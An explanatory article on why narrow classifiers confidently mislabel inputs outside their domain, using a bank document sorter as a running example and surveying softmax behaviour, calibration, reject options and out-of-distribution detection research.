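# Why narrow AI classifiers accept inputs outside their domain, and how input filters limit them

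## What a narrow classifier does with an input of the wrong kind

A narrow classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns every input to one or more classes from a fixed list. A bank might use one to sort the files its customers upload into passports, invoices and bank statements. Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of a toy animal by mistake. The list has no class for toys or for "not a document", so the classifier labels the picture a passport, with 94% confidence, and the next program tries to extract a passport number from it.

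The toy is a hypothetical example. The closest reported cases come from the Philippines, where buyers must register SIM cards with a photo and personal details. In September 2023, senators watched a video of a police officer activating SIM cards with an ID card showing a grinning monkey (DTiNews, *'Monkey' ID photo exposes loophole in Philippine SIM card law*, 2023). A week later, the country's anti-organised-crime commission registered cards for two cartoon characters (Global Voices, *Why do Bart Simpson and Monkey D. Luffy have registered SIM cards*, 2023). In August 2024, investigators told a House committee that they had succeeded again with a cat's photo and had also used blank documents (ABS-CBN, *Solons grill Globe after ID with cat photo used for SIM card*).

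None of this proves that a classifier misfired. Automated checks of this sort generally look at a file's size and format and may run text recognition, according to Manila Bulletin's *How fake ID with monkey photo pass the SIM registration process*, and a card with a monkey on it can pass all of these checks. One network's representative said that registrations went straight into the system before the network could review them, according to Biometric Update's *SIM registration system in Philippines accepts digital IDs with animal faces*. The blank documents are closer to the toy than the monkey card is, since the monkey card is still a card. The verification company Sumsub (2023) lists mannequins, pets and pictures of carpet among the things people have presented to identity checks, though as attempts and not as successes.

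Classifiers unrelated to identity provide firmer examples. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden described a phone app that detects plant diseases from pictures of leaves. When users pointed it at a computer keyboard, it reported a damaged crop. Years earlier, he had handed people a phone running AlexNet, an image network whose thousand classes came from the ImageNet competition. They pointed it at their own faces and got "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". ImageNet had no class for people, but most of its photographs of masks and seat belts had faces in them. AlexNet also labeled a dinner plate as a toilet seat, the nearest white round object among its classes.

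### Classes, training data and confidence scores

A class is one label on the list. Training data are examples that people have labelled, here scans marked "passport", "invoice" or "bank statement". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as often as possible. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to the automated analysis of images and video, describes the output as a prediction, or guess, with a confidence score for how certain the prediction is.

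The sorter's score only compares the classes with one another, so calling it certainty overstates what it measures. The sorter first gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the toy's logits are 4 for passport, 1 for invoice and 0 for bank statement. The powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so none is left for the possibility that no class applies. Three equal logits would give 33.3% each, and a sorter that simply takes the top class would still pick one. The split can be as lopsided for a toy as for a real passport, because the boundaries the sorter learned between kinds of document also extend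 to inputs that aren't documents.

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, observes that AI systems in general, not only image sorters, typically produce one of their usual outputs whatever the input, even random noise. He attributes this partly to training, because systems that answer questions about pictures had mostly learned from datasets in which every question had an answer, so they always gave one. Davis quotes other researchers' example of a system that answers "brown", with very high confidence, when asked the colour of the horse in a picture without a horse. Similarly, a chess program will accept a board on which one player has two kings, a position the rules of chess do not cover, and return a move.

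A high score is also less reliable on an open stream of inputs than in the laboratory. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) describes an origami classifier that researchers ran on YFCC100M, a very large public collection of images. It labelled 1,960,303 images as origami. Only 2 of the 87 with the highest scores, above 0.99999, were wrong, but fewer than half of a sample with scores between 0.9 and 0.99 showed any origami. According to Warden, this is partly because the scores assume that each class appears as often as it did in training. An animal classifier with a penguin class will still report penguins when used in the Amazon, and presumably all of those reports will be false.

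### How an input can depart from the training data

Researchers call any input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. The toy photograph is a wrong-type input, a different kind of thing from the training data, which the research literature calls "far" OOD. A residence permit sent to the bank's sorter is a near-OOD input, because it is an identity document but the sorter never learned a class for it. The sorter does have a class for a genuine passport from a new scanner or in a new layout, and may well classify it correctly. The bank will want to return the toy photograph to the customer, perhaps send the permit to a member of staff, and let the passport through.

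*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives mathematical definitions that fit two of these cases. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but the chance of each class y given the input x, p(y|x), stays the same, as with the passport from the new scanner, which is still a passport. In a label shift, the set of labels changes, as it would if customers began sending residence permits. The toy doesn't fit either definition well, because it is not a passport and the bank does not want to add a class for toys. It is excluded by a decision about what the system is for.

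Accuracy can fall steeply even on inputs much closer to the training data than a toy. Eberhardinger, Takenaka and Maucher (2026), in *Classification of Unseen Identity Documents for Document Forensics*, worked with a police collection of identity documents. Their system turns each image into a list of numbers, finds the five most similar documents in the training data and takes a majority vote on the label. With their best model, the vote gave the right document type for 88% of test images from familiar classes. When the training data held only one document of a type, accuracy was 25%, ranging from 10% to 41% across three random splits of the data. The issuing country was right 80% of the time for familiar classes, but only 29% of the time when the training data contained both the country and the document type, though never together.

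A document type with only one training example barely counts as a known class. The method cannot correctly label a type with no examples, because the vote can only return labels already in the database. Even a toy animal gets one of these labels, since it also has five nearest documents.

### Where each check acts

Developers should record what a system is for in its operating envelope, the written set of conditions, including input types, under which they claim its tested performance holds. Hodge and colleagues use the term operational design domain for much the same idea, and their example of something outside it is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. Standards give extensive guidance on how to write an envelope. The bank's envelope might cover scanned or photographed single pages of passports, invoices and bank statements.

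A written envelope stops nothing by itself. Something has to compare each upload with it, and that can happen at several points in the chain:

1. The upload reaches the input gate, a check that runs before the classifier and passes on only inputs of the intended type. The bank's gate has one thing to settle, document or not, and the toy should stop here.
2. The classifier computes its logits. If the developers gave it a reject class, an extra "none of these" class learned from examples of unwanted inputs, a fourth logit competes with the other three.
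3. An OOD detector scores how foreign the input is, often from the classifier's own outputs or internal features. Above a chosen threshold, the system discards the classifier's answer.
4. Anything that a check has turned away goes to the fallback, such as a request for a new upload or a person's desk.

Some developers train a classifier to reject unwanted inputs without adding an extra class, by setting the target for those inputs to zero in every class. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, includes human review as a fallback at the end of the verification chain, for cases that require it.

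Warden recommended a gate for the plant app, a separate small model trained on leaves and a random selection of other photographs. It runs first and stops with an error message if it finds nothing like a plant. He was warier of adding an "unknown" class, because the supply of images that could go into it is almost limitless and there is no obvious rule for choosing among them. If the class included an unlisted dog breed that looks nearly identical to a listed one, the classifier would also label some photographs of the listed breed as unknown. A gate needs counter-examples too, but choosing them is easier because "leaf or not" is a much coarser question than "which disease".

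Bui, Amigo and Marks (2021), in *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks*, use "input filter" for a check that runs before the classifier. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and an image with too large an error never reaches the classifier. Hodge and colleagues use "filter" for nearly the opposite, an OOD detector that is part of the model and uses its features. A filter in their sense takes less computation because there is only one algorithm to run, but its performance depends closely on the classifier's. They call a separate algorithm placed around the model a "wrapper". An input gate, or input filter in the everyday sense, is therefore closer to their wrapper. The match is loose because they describe wrappers as often specific to one model, whereas a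 gate that tells documents from toys could stand in front of any document classifier.

### Counting the errors

The false rejection rate of a gate or detector is the share of valid inputs it rejects, and its false acceptance rate is the share of invalid inputs it accepts. Both rates depend on the threshold. The invented counts below group 1,000 valid documents and 100 wrong-type uploads by the foreignness score a detector gave them.

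| Foreignness score | Valid documents | Wrong-type uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 5 |
| Middle | 80 | 15 |
| High | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

If the bank rejects only the high scores, it turns away 20 of the 1,000 valid documents (2%) and lets through 20 of the 100 wrong-type uploads (20%). If it rejects the middle scores as well, the false rejection rate rises to 10% and the false acceptance rate falls to 5%.

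AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random invalid input gets a higher foreignness score than a random valid one, with ties counting half. The inputs in the table form 100,000 such pairs. The invalid input scores higher in 91,900 pairs and ties in 7,300, so the AUROC is (91,900 + 3,650) / 100,000, or about 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

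That 0.96 can mislead a buyer because it doesn't reflect how rare toys are. Suppose 100,000 uploads arrive and 100 of them are of the wrong type. With the looser threshold, the bank stops 80 of the 100 but also rejects 1,998 good documents. About 96 of every 100 rejections would affect customers who had done nothing wrong. Hodge and colleagues ask developers to set a measurable target, such as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of using a phrase like "a robust OOD detector".

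*IRFL* (2023), a paper on figurative language in images, shows how researchers can choose a threshold. To remove documents from a set of images, the team used a model to score how well each image matched the phrases "a document", "a page of a book" and "a contract". They sorted 20 sampled images at each of 13 score levels into documents and non-documents, then searched more finely around the best range. They settled on a threshold of 18.77, which caught every document and wrongly removed 1% of the other images. If the bank used the same check to admit only documents, it would reject no documents and admit 1% of other images, though samples of that size cannot guarantee either figure on the bank's own traffic.

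### What held-out accuracy leaves out

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. Developers usually measure it on held-out test data, which they set aside before training. These examples come from the same collection as the training data and use the same set of labels. The bank's test set contains only passports, invoices and bank statements. It could not include a toy, because no label on the list would be correct for one. Two sorters could therefore both reach 99% accuracy and treat toys completely differently. Such tests are based on the premise that training, testing and later use all draw on the same distribution of inputs, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

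That assumption lowers accuracy when real uploads include foreign inputs. If a share q of uploads is foreign and the classifier has no way to reject them, it gets all of them wrong, and an accuracy of a falls to a(1 − q). Bui and colleagues saw this with a classifier for 43 German traffic signs. When they mixed 12,600 sign images with 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs of animals, vehicles and other things, accuracy dropped to about 33%. Signs made up 39% of the mix, so no classifier without a way to reject inputs could have scored higher than 39%.

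Harder test sets help, but they cover only the departures that someone has thought to include. Eberhardinger and colleagues found the fall to 25% because they deliberately held back nearly all the documents of certain types, but every image in their collection still came from an identity document. Singal (2026), in *Inside DHS's RIVR*, describes how the US Department of Homeland Security tests identity document software with genuine and counterfeit IDs, smartphone images and independent measurements of error rates. A counterfeit licence is a hard case for such software, but it is still the right type of input, so a good result against counterfeits doesn't show what a sorter does with a toy. To measure that, a tester has to give the sorter toys and count how many it accepts.

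## Theory: why the classifier gives a confident answer

The toy's 94% has several causes, some better established than others. Softmax must divide 100% among the listed classes as a matter of arithmetic. A theorem shows that a common kind of network approaches 100% confidence far from its training data, though photographs do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. A good deal of experimental evidence supports the idea that the sorter relies on incidental features, such as a pale rectangle.

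### The closed list

For a classifier with n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, softmax gives class k the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)],

where exp(z) means e to the power z. The toy's logits of 4, 1 and 0 gave 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Suppose a photograph of a carpet produces −6, −9 and −10. Every class has responded far more weakly, but the probabilities come out the same. Each logit is 10 lower than before, which multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by exp(−10), and the factor cancels. Softmax keeps the differences between logits and discards their overall level, which some OOD detectors therefore read from the logits directly.

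*Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) attributes the high scores of unknown inputs to this comparison between classes, because the class an input most resembles easily outscores the others. Having fewer classes also raises the lowest possible top score. The dog-or-cat network that Bui and colleagues use as an example must label a kumquat as one or the other, and with only two classes its top score can't fall below 50%.

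The classifier gives the toy a label because its list of classes is closed, but the label gets 94% because the gaps between logits are wide. They are wide partly because of the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. With two classes, widening the gap from 3 to 6 cuts the loss on an example from 0.049 to 0.002. Training therefore widens the gaps on documents without limiting them on toys.

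### Separate yes-or-no outputs

A developer can replace softmax with one sigmoid per class, 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)), which turns each logit into a probability independently. The toy's logits then give 98% for passport, 73% for invoice and 50% for bank statement. The carpet's logits give less than 0.3% for every class, which the system can treat as "none of these".

A foreign input may not produce three low logits. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) train such outputs with a loss that adds −log p for the right class and −log(1 − p) for each of the others. Every document in the bank's training data is therefore a positive example for one output and a negative example for the other two, and no document is a negative example for all three. The passport output has been trained to be low for invoices and bank statements. If the absence of a face was enough to reject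 those, the output may well be high for a doll, which also has a face.

Replacing softmax with sigmoids helps somewhat in practice. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks* reports lower scores for unknown inputs with sigmoids than with softmax. Padhy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, mixed in foreign images, and measured accuracy on the inputs that scored above a threshold. The sigmoid versions were more accurate across a wide range of thresholds. However, two sigmoid outputs can be high at once, and the usual score is just the highest output, so it doesn't show the conflict. *SLOVA* (2022) identifies this weakness and instead scores the chance that one class applies and the others do not. If the toy classifier's three outputs were independent, that would be 0.98 × 0.27 × 0.50, or about 13%.

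Padhy and colleagues also tried setting each logit to minus the distance between the input's internal features and a learned centre for the class. Distances of 6, 9 and 10 give the carpet's logits, so softmax again gives the nearest class 93.6%. Distances of 106, 109 and 110 would also give it 93.6%. A sigmoid, doubled so that a distance of zero scores 100%, gives the nearest class only 0.5% at a distance of 6. This version had the best calibration on altered images, but it was poor at telling foreign inputs from valid ones that the network had misclassified, because both got low scores. It was also hard to train with as many classes as ImageNet has.

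Developers can train a softmax classifier to be less confident on inputs outside its domain by giving it examples of them, but the effect may not extend to inputs unlike those examples. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier on its usual photographs plus an equal number of noise images, for which the target was 10% for every class. Its average confidence in the top class fell from 82.5% to the ideal 10.0% on noise, and from 80.0% to 32.7% on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training data but show other things, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

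### Far from the training data

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units, with the usual layers between them, is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a straight-line function of the input, zₖ = vₖ·x + aₖ, where x is the list of pixel values, vₖ is a list of weights for that region, and aₖ is a constant.

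Hein and colleagues proved that, as a result, multiplying almost any input x by an ever larger number α, which moves it far from the data, drives the softmax probability of one class towards 1. The regions are finite in number, and a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it, so the scaled input eventually reaches a last region and stays there. In that region each logit equals α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, so the gap between two classes grows linearly with α, and the probability of the class with the largest slope tends to 1. The theorem requires that no region give two classes identical weights, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network failing this condition.

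Suppose the classifier has only two classes, passport and invoice. In the last region, let the passport logit be 0.6α + 0.5 and the invoice logit be 0.2α + 1.3.

| α | Passport logit minus invoice logit | Probability of passport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 40.1% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 96.1% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 99.9% |

Dividing both logits by a constant still leads to high confidence, but at a larger α. With a divisor of 10, the sorter's confidence is 67% at α = 20 and 99.96% at α = 200. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment to the outputs can detect these inputs.

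Pixel values have a maximum, however, so multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 20 no longer gives a valid image, and the theorem does not directly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the results to the permitted range, and the classifiers still gave over 98% of the images confidence above 95%. With a factor of 8.1, though, clipping sets nearly nine in ten pixel values to the maximum, so the result looks more like overexposed static than an image a bank's customer would upload.

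Other designs behave differently. Hein and colleagues proved nearly the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored training examples. Far enough from those examples, all the logits approach zero and each of the n classes gets a probability of about 1/n. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) examines layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard spread. Its theory, which assumes infinitely wide networks, shows that a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound however distant the input. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In small experiments consistent with this theory, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those of networks with layer normalisation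 soon levelled off.

A classifier can be highly confident even when its outputs are bounded. The toy model reached 94% confidence with a gap of only 3 between its top two logits, and a network with layer normalisation can easily produce a gap that large.

### Ordinary foreign images

A toy photograph is outside the classifier's domain but is not magnified, and classifiers are usually less confident on images like that than on valid ones. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average top confidence of 99.1% on digits, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 49.2% on greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles. Even the lowest of these is far above the 10% it would give if it rated all ten digits equally likely. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had already shown that this confidence, the softmax score, is misleading when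 read alone but ranks inputs from outside the domain below valid ones more often than chance would.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. The more a test set differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to one constant answer, the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights less well, so the values they produce shrink from layer to layer, until the constants built into the network largely determine the output.

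For a softmax classifier, that constant answer is each class's share of the training data. Kang and colleagues call it maximally cautious, which is accurate when the classes are balanced. But if 90% of the bank's training documents were passports, the answer would be "passport, 90%", and a toy that set off no learned feature could get a confident label for that reason alone. Kang and colleagues also focused their experiments on shifts in which the original labels still apply, such as rotated digits and sketches of familiar objects. They found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and do not yet know exactly when the pattern holds.

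Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, reached a similar view and put it into a formula. Let s be the strength of the features that the network finds in an input, and let c, which runs from −1 to 1, be how closely their pattern matches that of the nearest class. Under simplifying assumptions about how a trained network arranges its classes, the top probability is

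1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−s[1/(n − 1) + c])).

With three classes, a strong and familiar pattern (s = 5, c = 1) scores 99.9%, and a weak, less familiar one (s = 2, c = 0.5) scores 79%. Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual drawings of confidence rising with distance are misleading. The drawings show two-dimensional inputs, which they say have no features to extract, so the most obvious way to make an input foreign is to magnify it. They also gave about 100 million random patterns to a classifier of tiny black-and-white digits, and the highest-scoring patterns all contained traces of digits.

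Softmax scores still miss many foreign images. Pearce and colleagues trained a standard image network on each of five collections and tested it on the other four, and the average AUROC was 0.884. They attributed 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0 mainly to foreign inputs that land in regions of high confidence, as in the ReLU theorem. They attributed another 7.4 points to feature overlap, where the network converts a foreign image and a valid one into the same internal values, so no score computed from those values can tell them apart.

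High-confidence regions mattered more for the digit and clothing collections, while overlap mattered more for the three collections of colour photographs, reaching 17.5 points for CIFAR-100. Networks first trained on ImageNet lost almost nothing to either cause. The method counts everything that a statistical model of the valid features failed to catch as overlap, so a poor model would exaggerate the overlap.

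### Features that are enough to separate the classes

Overlap naturally results from training that rewards only what separates the listed classes. If passports are the only documents in the bank's data with a face on them, a centred face may be enough for the sorter to answer "passport". If customers photographed their passports on a table but scanned everything else, a pale rectangle on a darker background may also be enough. A photo of a toy animal lying on a sheet of paper could have both features. Relying on them would not reduce the sorter's accuracy on its test set, because the test documents follow the same patterns.

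In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on other data. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. They also cite a pneumonia detector that could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

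Those systems gave wrong answers about valid inputs, but pictures in which the object is missing are more relevant to a document sorter. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents earlier results for networks that had learned to sort waterbirds from landbirds. A detector based on the softmax score caught only about 25% of pictures that showed water or land with no bird, and the best of five existing detectors caught about 42%. The scenery was apparently enough to make the pictures look valid. The same effect probably explains why Warden's users had their faces labelled "oxygen mask".

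Geirhos and colleagues partly blame the training objective, because a network trained with the standard loss tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They doubt that more data alone would solve this, because large datasets also contain systematic biases. For example, any passports the bank added to its training data would still all have faces.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for inputs that such features would accept. They altered images at random, kept whichever scored highest for each class, and repeated the process. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier gave at least 99.99% confidence to static that looked nothing like a digit. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median score was only 21.6%, although 45 of the thousand classes had an image above 99%. When they used a method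 that favours regular patterns, the median rose to 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

Many of these "fooling images" contained recognisable fragments of their class. The baseball image showed red stitching on white, the starfish image had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the remote control image showed a grid of buttons. Deleting some of the repeated elements often lowered the score a little, which suggested to Nguyen and colleagues that the network had learned parts and textures more than whole objects. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, so the features were not specific to one training run.

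Their leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, but not p(x), the probability of encountering that input at all. Training only has to place boundaries between the classes, and the region on the passport side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that real passports occupy. An image in that region that is far from the boundary gets a high passport score, however strange it is.

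Fooling images prove that such regions exist in the networks tested. They don't show how often an accidental upload falls in one, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately searched for images with high scores. The team also retrained the networks with an added class for fooling images, then evolved new ones against the retrained networks, with mixed results. For AlexNet the median score fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the digit classifier was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as at the start. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

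### Why calibration does not solve the problem

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that of 100 answers with a score of 80%, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were often overconfident, and that a correction called temperature scaling worked well on most of their datasets. The developer chooses a constant T that makes the scores fit a set of labelled examples, then divides every logit by T. With T = 2, the toy's logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its top score drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. The top scores for a genuine passport with the same logits and for the carpet also drop to 73.6%. Temperature scaling rescales the gaps between logits but cannot recover their overall level, which softmax discards.

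Calibration also depends on the inputs a classifier receives. Suppose the bank's sorter gives 1,000 documents a score of 94% and labels 940 of them correctly. If 100 toys then get the same score, accuracy at that score falls to 940 out of 1,100, or 85%, even though the sorter hasn't changed. The right score for the toys alone would be zero, but softmax can't give that score because the largest of three probabilities is never below 33.3%.

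Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which covers systems that locate objects in images, notes that temperature scaling still depends on a validation set that resembles the data in use, and that calibration often fails when the data change.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect by applying 80 kinds and strengths of distortion to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low for mild distortions, but the error rose sharply for stronger ones. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, did better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When a digit classifier received pictures from an entirely different dataset, it gave confident answers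 under most of the methods they tried.

Temperature scaling did better when Ovadia and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 classifiers images of house numbers, which are outside their domain. It spread the probabilities more evenly than any other method they tested. Newer networks may also be better calibrated to begin with. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares many architectures and finds that those with the best calibration on familiar data are also the best calibrated on a range of unfamiliar test sets. However, those sets contain unusual images of known classes, so the results are little evidence of how the networks would handle toys.

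*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) includes a harder test, in which half the images in a stream were foreign. Networks trained only on valid images had much larger calibration errors on this stream than networks also trained on foreign images, although the latter were badly calibrated on valid images before temperature scaling. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports better separation of unknown classes without foreign training examples, using a training method that reshapes the network's features as well as its scores. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ensembles often improve calibration under moderate shifts but can still be confidently wrong when the content of the input is very different.

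## Theory: what can be proved about detecting foreign inputs

Developers who can't make a classifier less confident about toys can still let it decline to answer. Theorists have studied this option since the 1950s. What they can prove depends heavily on what they assume about foreign inputs, and they derived the oldest rule by assuming there are none.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived an optimal rule for refusing in a 1957 paper on character recognition and returned to the subject in 1970. In the simplest version, a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c. If the most probable class has probability p_max, answering with it costs 1 − p_max on average, so the system should refuse when

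1 − p_max ≥ c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the equivalent form, which is to refuse when p_max ≤ 1 − c. If a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal cost w_c, w_e and w_r, then c is (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c), a ratio that appears in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). Suppose a misfiled document costs the bank €20, a refusal costs €2 because staff must check the document, and a correct answer costs nothing. Then c is 0.1, and the system should answer only when its top probability is above 90%. The toy scored 93.6%, so the system still calls it a passport.

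Chow assumed complete knowledge of how common each class is and of its probability given the input, which developers rarely have, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. Better estimates of these class probabilities would not help with the toy, though, because they add up to one over the listed classes. Let r be the probability that an input is foreign. The chance that the top answer is right is then (1 − r)p_max, and the system should refuse when

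(1 − r)p_max ≤ 1 − c.

Chow's rule is the case r = 0. For a toy, r should be close to 1, so the system would refuse it whatever its softmax score. But the classifier estimates only p_max, not r. Most later theory concerns whether a system can learn r, or some substitute for it, without examples of foreign inputs.

### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) treats recognition with unknown classes as a constrained minimisation problem. It counts both the usual errors on labelled examples and open space risk, which is the risk of giving a known label to regions far from any training example. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) describes these regions as "the space beyond the reasonable support of known classes" and extends the idea to non-linear classifiers with many classes.

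Suppose the sorter describes each image by two numbers, and all real passports fall within a circle of radius 1. If the sorter accepts everything on one side of a straight boundary as a passport, it accepts half of any disc centred on that boundary. For a disc of radius 10, that half has an area of 157, and the passport circle fills 2% of it. For a disc of radius 100, the circle fills 0.02%. If the sorter instead accepts only points within 1.5 of the circle's centre, the circle fills 44% of the accepted area, however large the disc.

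Hein and colleagues proved that a threshold on a ReLU network's softmax score does not close off the region in this way. A closed region protects against distant inputs, but the toy may not be distant in the features the sorter uses, since it also has a face and a pale rectangle. The area of the empty space is also a poor guide to how often foreign inputs will arrive, because customers will never upload most of the inputs that lie there.

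### Modelling the training data

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that classifiers never learn p(x), the probability of the input itself. An obvious remedy is to train a second model to estimate p(x) and reject inputs for which this estimate, called the likelihood, is low. Models that estimate p(x) are called generative because they can also produce new examples.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to foreign images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles and measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house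 numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image. A Glow model trained on clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models barely changed it.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers sit "inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. In a one-dimensional example, valid inputs might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while foreign inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The foreign inputs cluster near the peak of the valid inputs' curve, so their log-likelihood under that curve is on average only 0.03 below the maximum, compared with 0.5 for valid inputs. The team used a rough approximation to derive a similar result for a simplified version of Glow, and confirmed that making images greyer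 raised their likelihood. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that models of Glow's type learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training images.

Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits for the CIFAR-10 model. If a model of the bank's documents behaved the same way, a filter based on likelihood would accept a blank page, like the blank documents investigators used to register SIM cards.

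### Typical inputs and probable inputs

The most probable outcome can be one that nobody ever observes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which has a chance of about 6.5 in 10²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that 100 flips give exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time. The typical set consists of the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average. In many dimensions, it can lie far from the point of highest density. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, that point is the centre, but almost all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it.

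*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed rejecting inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of one or more inputs and rejects the batch if the result differs from the training average by more than a threshold set using held-out valid data. It caught several of the foreign datasets that a plain likelihood threshold had missed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. It also misses foreign inputs whose −log p(x) is close to the training average.

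Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the explanation that house numbers are probable but untypical members of the CIFAR-10 distribution. House numbers would have to be possible members of it, yet nobody would expect to draw one however many samples they took. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true probability is zero and that the models estimate it badly. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, had taken the opposite view, that a failed likelihood test need not mean a badly calibrated model.

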